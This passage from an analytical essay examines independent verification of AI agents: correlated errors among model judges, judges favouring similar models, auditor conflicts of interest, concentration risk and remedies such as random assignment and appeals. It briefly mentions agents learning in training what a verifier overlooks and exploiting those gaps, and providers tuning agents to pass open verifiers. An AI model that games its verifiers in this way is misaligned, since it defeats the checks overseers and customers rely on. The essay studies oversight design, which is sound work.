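Kohli also calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth. For k judges with an average correlation ρ, a standard formula gives

`k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2`

A panel of similar judges can't provide more than 1/ρ independent votes, or about 2.6, however many judges join it, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so even a unanimous verdict deserves some doubt. Human annotators also shared errors, but less so, and were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes by the same measure.

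Judging pairs of sentences is much simpler than judging an agent's trace, and the models are about a year old. But there is little reason to expect newer models to be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with a third by chance, and 42% of the time on the other, which covered 349 models, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

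Errors can be highly correlated without a shared blind spot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The paper measures error as the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. These correlations therefore shouldn't go into the formula above.

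Judges also tend to overrate agents that resemble them. Goel and colleagues asked nine judge models to mark the answers of 39 other models without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version with known solutions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across all the judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher scores, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. An airline whose agent and verifier use similar models can therefore expect more false acceptances. Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk only if its mistakes differ from the agent's.

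A different kind of model may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected decision models, which don't write out any reasoning, to make different mistakes from ordinary language models. They compared both with human judgments on essays, chatbot replies and other texts. Language-model judges repeated 96% of the wrong verdicts that Jev, a decision model, was most confident about, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Passing the uncertain cases from a decision model to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight. Some of these shared "errors" may come from models and people interpreting the grades differently, but a company that wanted its verifiers to match human judgment would still gain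 little from adding a second verifier.

Some evidence suggests that judges of agents can fail in different ways. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six strong models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, as judges of long runs. All were biased, but some flagged many correct runs while others missed many real failures. Combining a strict judge with a lenient one does not necessarily reduce shared errors, because the lenient judge may miss everything the strict one misses and more. A buyer therefore has to measure how many violations both verifiers miss. If each misses 100 of the same 1,000 violations, 10 shared misses would suggest independence, and 64 would mean a correlation of 0.6.

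### When the checked party chooses the checker

A verifier may also know that something is wrong and not report it. This is a particular risk when the company under review hires the verifier and can replace it.

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required certain polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these incentives. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. Under the new rules:

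- the regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the heaviest polluters. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the difference can't be explained only by the new system attracting more honest people. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment for its environmental audits.

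A simple inequality explains why the combination could work. A verifier that cares only about money reports a violation honestly if

`b × L > d × W`

where b is the chance that a recheck exposes a false report, L is what the verifier then loses, W is the value of the client, and d is how much an honest bad report raises the chance of losing that client. Suppose a client is worth $50,000 and an honest bad report makes losing it 40 percentage points more likely. Honesty then costs the verifier $20,000 on average. If rechecks expose 5% of false reports, the penalty has to exceed $400,000, but if they expose 20%, $100,000 is enough. Random assignment reduces d to almost zero, so even a small penalty can work. The experiment introduced most of the changes together, so it can't show precisely how much each one contributed.

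The experiment concerned air and water pollution, where engineers can repeat a measurement. A second verifier can similarly recheck a trace against an objective policy, such as a cap on payments. But honest verifiers may disagree about a subjective policy, and penalising every disagreement would push them towards the answer they expect others to give.

A verifier can face pressure from a company even if the company doesn't pay it. METR takes no money from Anthropic for its evaluations, but it needs Anthropic's permission to see internal data and would lose much of its influence if Anthropic withdrew that permission. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too many personal ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies,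 and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

METR's published conclusions are some evidence against the charge that it only says what Anthropic wants to hear. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic's best guess that the risk was low, but they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In its November review, METR also agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These disagreements show that METR can publish unwelcome findings, but not whether it leaves others out. A company's power to veto a review may also affect how people write it, even if the veto is never used.

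*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what independence would require. Evaluators should have full editorial control, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and have funding that continues even if their report is unflattering. Companies should be able to redact findings only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy. Some signatories work for evaluation organisations that would gain from more demand for their services, but several of the conditions would restrict those organisations.

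One of the letter's conditions is that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates. Accenture seems not to meet it. In December 2025, it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it. A large consultancy can meet those criteria more easily than the letter's condition.

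### One idea of good conduct for everybody

Even an accurate and honest verifier has to interpret vague rules. When there are many verifiers, their interpretations differ, and a company can look for a verifier whose interpretation suits its customers. If one verifier dominates, its interpretation becomes the standard in practice. Providers will train and adjust their agents to pass its checks, even where local rules or customers' wishes are different.

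Suppose a dominant verifier marks an agent down for asking more than one question before a booking. Most travellers may be happy with this, but a traveller who uses a wheelchair may need the agent to ask four questions about the aircraft and the transfer. Providers now have a reason to remove those questions for everyone, although no rule forbids them, and the airline may not know why its supplier changed the agent.

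Model judges already seem to share some conventions that differ from people's. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, Jev and all three main language-model judges gave lower average grades than human raters on six of seven sets of graded texts. The gap was widest on essays by people learning English. On those essays, Jev matched the human consensus in 13% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna did in 14%, while a single human rater matched the other raters in 51%. Part of this gap comes from rounding, because nearly half of the human averages fell exactly between two grades and the researchers rounded them up. The judges also agreed with each other more than with people, so a learner who asked another model for a second opinion would often get the same low grade. A model doesn't have to be this strict, since The Decider matched people on 47% of these essays.

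A verifier can use a general method that takes local rules and preferences as inputs, but it still has to rely on its own assumptions for anything nobody has written down. Users can object to those assumptions only if the verifier publishes them.

A dominant verifier may also settle on a method too early. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would undermine human control, so talk of "auditing" such claims is premature. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that many people can develop and criticise the methods. Settling too early is less of a risk for refunds, where the rules are older and clearer, than for new questions such as what counts as fair persuasion by a shopping agent.

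### When one verifier fails

If twenty airlines each use a different verifier, and each verifier has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given month, about one airline is affected in an average month. If all twenty use the same verifier, the average is the same, but every airline is affected in 5% of months and none in the others. Staff and reserves that can handle one airline's wrong refunds may not cope with twenty airlines' at once. An insurance fund that covers ten payouts, like the one in the earlier example, would run out.

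A shared verifier is also a better target, because an attacker who finds one request that it wrongly approves can use that request against every airline that uses it. An agent that has learned in training what the verifier overlooks can exploit those gaps just as widely.

False alarms can also become universal. If one widely used verifier wrongly rejects a small company's agent, the company can't easily find another that will accept it. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, with real CVs and job descriptions. Each employer invited the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers that chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no invitation. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none. Employers could have good reasons to reject the same weak applicants, so the difference may not all be error. Kim and colleagues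 also cite theoretical work finding that applicants can benefit on average when employers use the same model, because those who get offers have more choice.

A verifier that works with several competing developers may also hold secrets about each one, such as its unreleased models and security weaknesses. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in its *Update on Security at METR*. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes that no sensitive information leaked, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

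Embedding assessors inside AI companies may limit what a break-in at a verifier exposes. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that assessors who work inside a company can see more under stronger security controls. If METR's staff read Anthropic's files on Anthropic's computers, a break-in at METR would expose fewer of those files. The staff would still take away what they remember and what they write in their reports.

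### What a large verifier does better

Concentration also has advantages. When METR assessed four developers in one exercise, readers could compare the results more easily than if each company had hired its own assessor with its own methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), argues for common reporting principles partly because they make results comparable. Such principles can provide some of this benefit without a dominant verifier, but somebody has to write them and check that evaluators follow them.

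A large verifier can also bring scarce experts together. If only thirty people in a field can judge a certain kind of failure, five teams of six may each lack a skill that one team of thirty would have. A large verifier also sees more failures, including rare ones, and can learn from them.

It is cheaper to find out how accurate one verifier is than twenty. Measuring a miss rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes roughly 384 labelled violations:

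`1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 384`

Twenty verifiers would each need their own test, although they could all use the same 384 runs if those runs stayed secret. Error rates also differ between domains, so a large verifier saves money only where many customers work in the same domain.

Many verifiers aren't necessarily more accurate than one. In Kohli's tests, the best single model did about as well as the panel's majority vote on one dataset and better on the other two, by 84.2% to 77.7% in one case. The weaker judges made similar mistakes and outvoted the best one. A company that knows which verifier is best for its work may do better to use it alone and spend the savings on human checks. But it can know which is best only if there are alternatives and somebody compares them.

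Having more verifiers can even make things worse if the provider gets to choose. Suppose five independent verifiers would each approve an unsafe agent 10% of the time. If the provider can try them all and show only the approval, an unsafe agent gets a certificate with probability

`1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%`

With one verifier, or with one drawn at random from the five, the probability is 10%.

### Comparing the remedies

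The remedies address different risks, and the evidence for most of them is thin.

| Remedy | Risk it mainly reduces | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled fees and rechecks | verifiers that please their clients | a large field experiment, in pollution audits | needs several competent verifiers and a way to establish the truth |
| Accreditation | incompetent or conflicted verifiers | no direct test for AI agents | can keep new verifiers out |
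| Verifiers built on different models | one model's blind spots | several measurements, which show limited gains | models share many errors |
| Open verifiers | hidden errors and assumptions | no direct test | providers can train agents to pass them |
| Checks run by users | neglect of private or unusual preferences | a small test of kept records | each user sees only her own runs |
| Appeals | false alarms and unsuitable standards | no direct test | few people appeal a mistake that benefits them |

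Random assignment and pooled fees are the safeguards with the best evidence. For customer-service agents, a regulator or trade body could collect a fee from every airline, assign verifiers at random, and have a second verifier recheck a sample of the runs the first one passed, without knowing the first verdict. This would currently be hard to do for the leading AI developers because so few organisations have the necessary skill, security and access. Choosing at random between only two verifiers offers little protection, especially if both depend on the same donors or share an office.

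Accreditation could help enlarge the pool of verifiers by giving companies a reason to trust those they don't know. The AI Evaluator Forum points to AEF-1, an existing set of terms for evaluations that METR, SecureBio and the research organisation Transluce have begun to use. But requirements for expensive security and large reserves would favour organisations that already have them. One way to limit this is to accredit verifiers for narrow tasks, so that a small firm could qualify to check hotel bookings without showing that it can assess a frontier model.

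Several verifiers are most useful when they rely on different evidence and methods, not just on models from different companies. Kohli found that the first five judges supplied 90% of the independence that all nine provided, and that better ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. A fixed rule, a model judge and a person who reads a random sample are likely to differ more than three model judges do. In the earlier test, for example, fixed checks caught 12 violations that a model missed.

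An operator that uses two verifiers must also decide what happens when they disagree. Suppose each wrongly flags 10% of good runs. If a flag from either one is enough to reject a run, 19% of good runs are rejected when the errors are independent, and 13.6% when their correlation is 0.6. Requiring both flags rejects fewer good runs, but lets through any violation that only one verifier detects. An airline could let either verifier block a large payment, but require flags from both to block a seat change.

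Disagreements between evaluators are worth publishing, because readers who get only a joint verdict can't tell that one evaluator found the evidence adequate and another didn't. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several organisations and let them explain how their conclusions differ.

**Open verifiers** let outsiders look for blind spots and unstated assumptions. For example, the Decider's weights and details of its training data are public. But an open verifier is also easier to fool, because a provider can test its agent against the verifier as often as it likes. The operator could publish the rules and software but keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly. Payment caps and other exact rules need little secrecy, because an agent can pass only by complying.

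**Checks run by users** are the only remedy here that can apply a preference the user won't share with anyone. A traveller's own software could compare a booking with her real price limit or medical needs and tell only her the result. Such checks would cost almost nothing at the prices Rao and Callison-Burch report for decision models, although nobody has shown that these models judge bookings well. The traveller also needs a reliable copy of the trace, which is why one user's signed checkpoint mattered in the insurance tests. Her software can't detect that the agent treated another customer better, and users with less time or skill may not run such checks at all.

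Appeals deal with the cases that a general verifier handles badly. A customer whose refund was wrongly refused can explain her circumstances to a person with authority to change the result. That person should know the local rules and not work for the verifier. Appeals can't replace random rechecks, because they do little about false acceptances. Open challenges, as in the Operator system, would let outsiders dispute those too.

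For assessors inside AI companies, the equivalent of an appeal is being able to raise concerns above the managers they are assessing. GovAI recommends clear procedures for escalating concerns, along with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Four-month projects like Apollo Research's at OpenAI don't yet amount to continuous assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Readers could then see which claims nobody has checked.

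### Independent verifiers in law

Most current arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic describes this as a pledge to "partner" with them, which leaves each company free to decide whom it invites.

Some legislators have proposed giving private verifiers an official role, under names such as "independent verification organisation". California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was an early example. The original bill would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The attorney general could have revoked the licence of an organisation that lost its independence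 from the AI industry. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025.

A legal defence of this kind would give developers a strong reason to seek certificates, and their fees could support more verifiers. It would also make a lenient verifier very valuable to them. A developer that expects $10 million in claims would pay far more for a certificate than a careful assessment costs, and the injured customers, who have no say in the choice of verifier, would bear the loss. A law could reduce this danger by assigning verifiers at random, or by making a verifier pay part of the damages when an agent it approved causes harm. Shared liability gives verifiers a reason to be careful, but it also favours those with the largest reserves, so it would add to the concentration that Catalini and colleagues predict.
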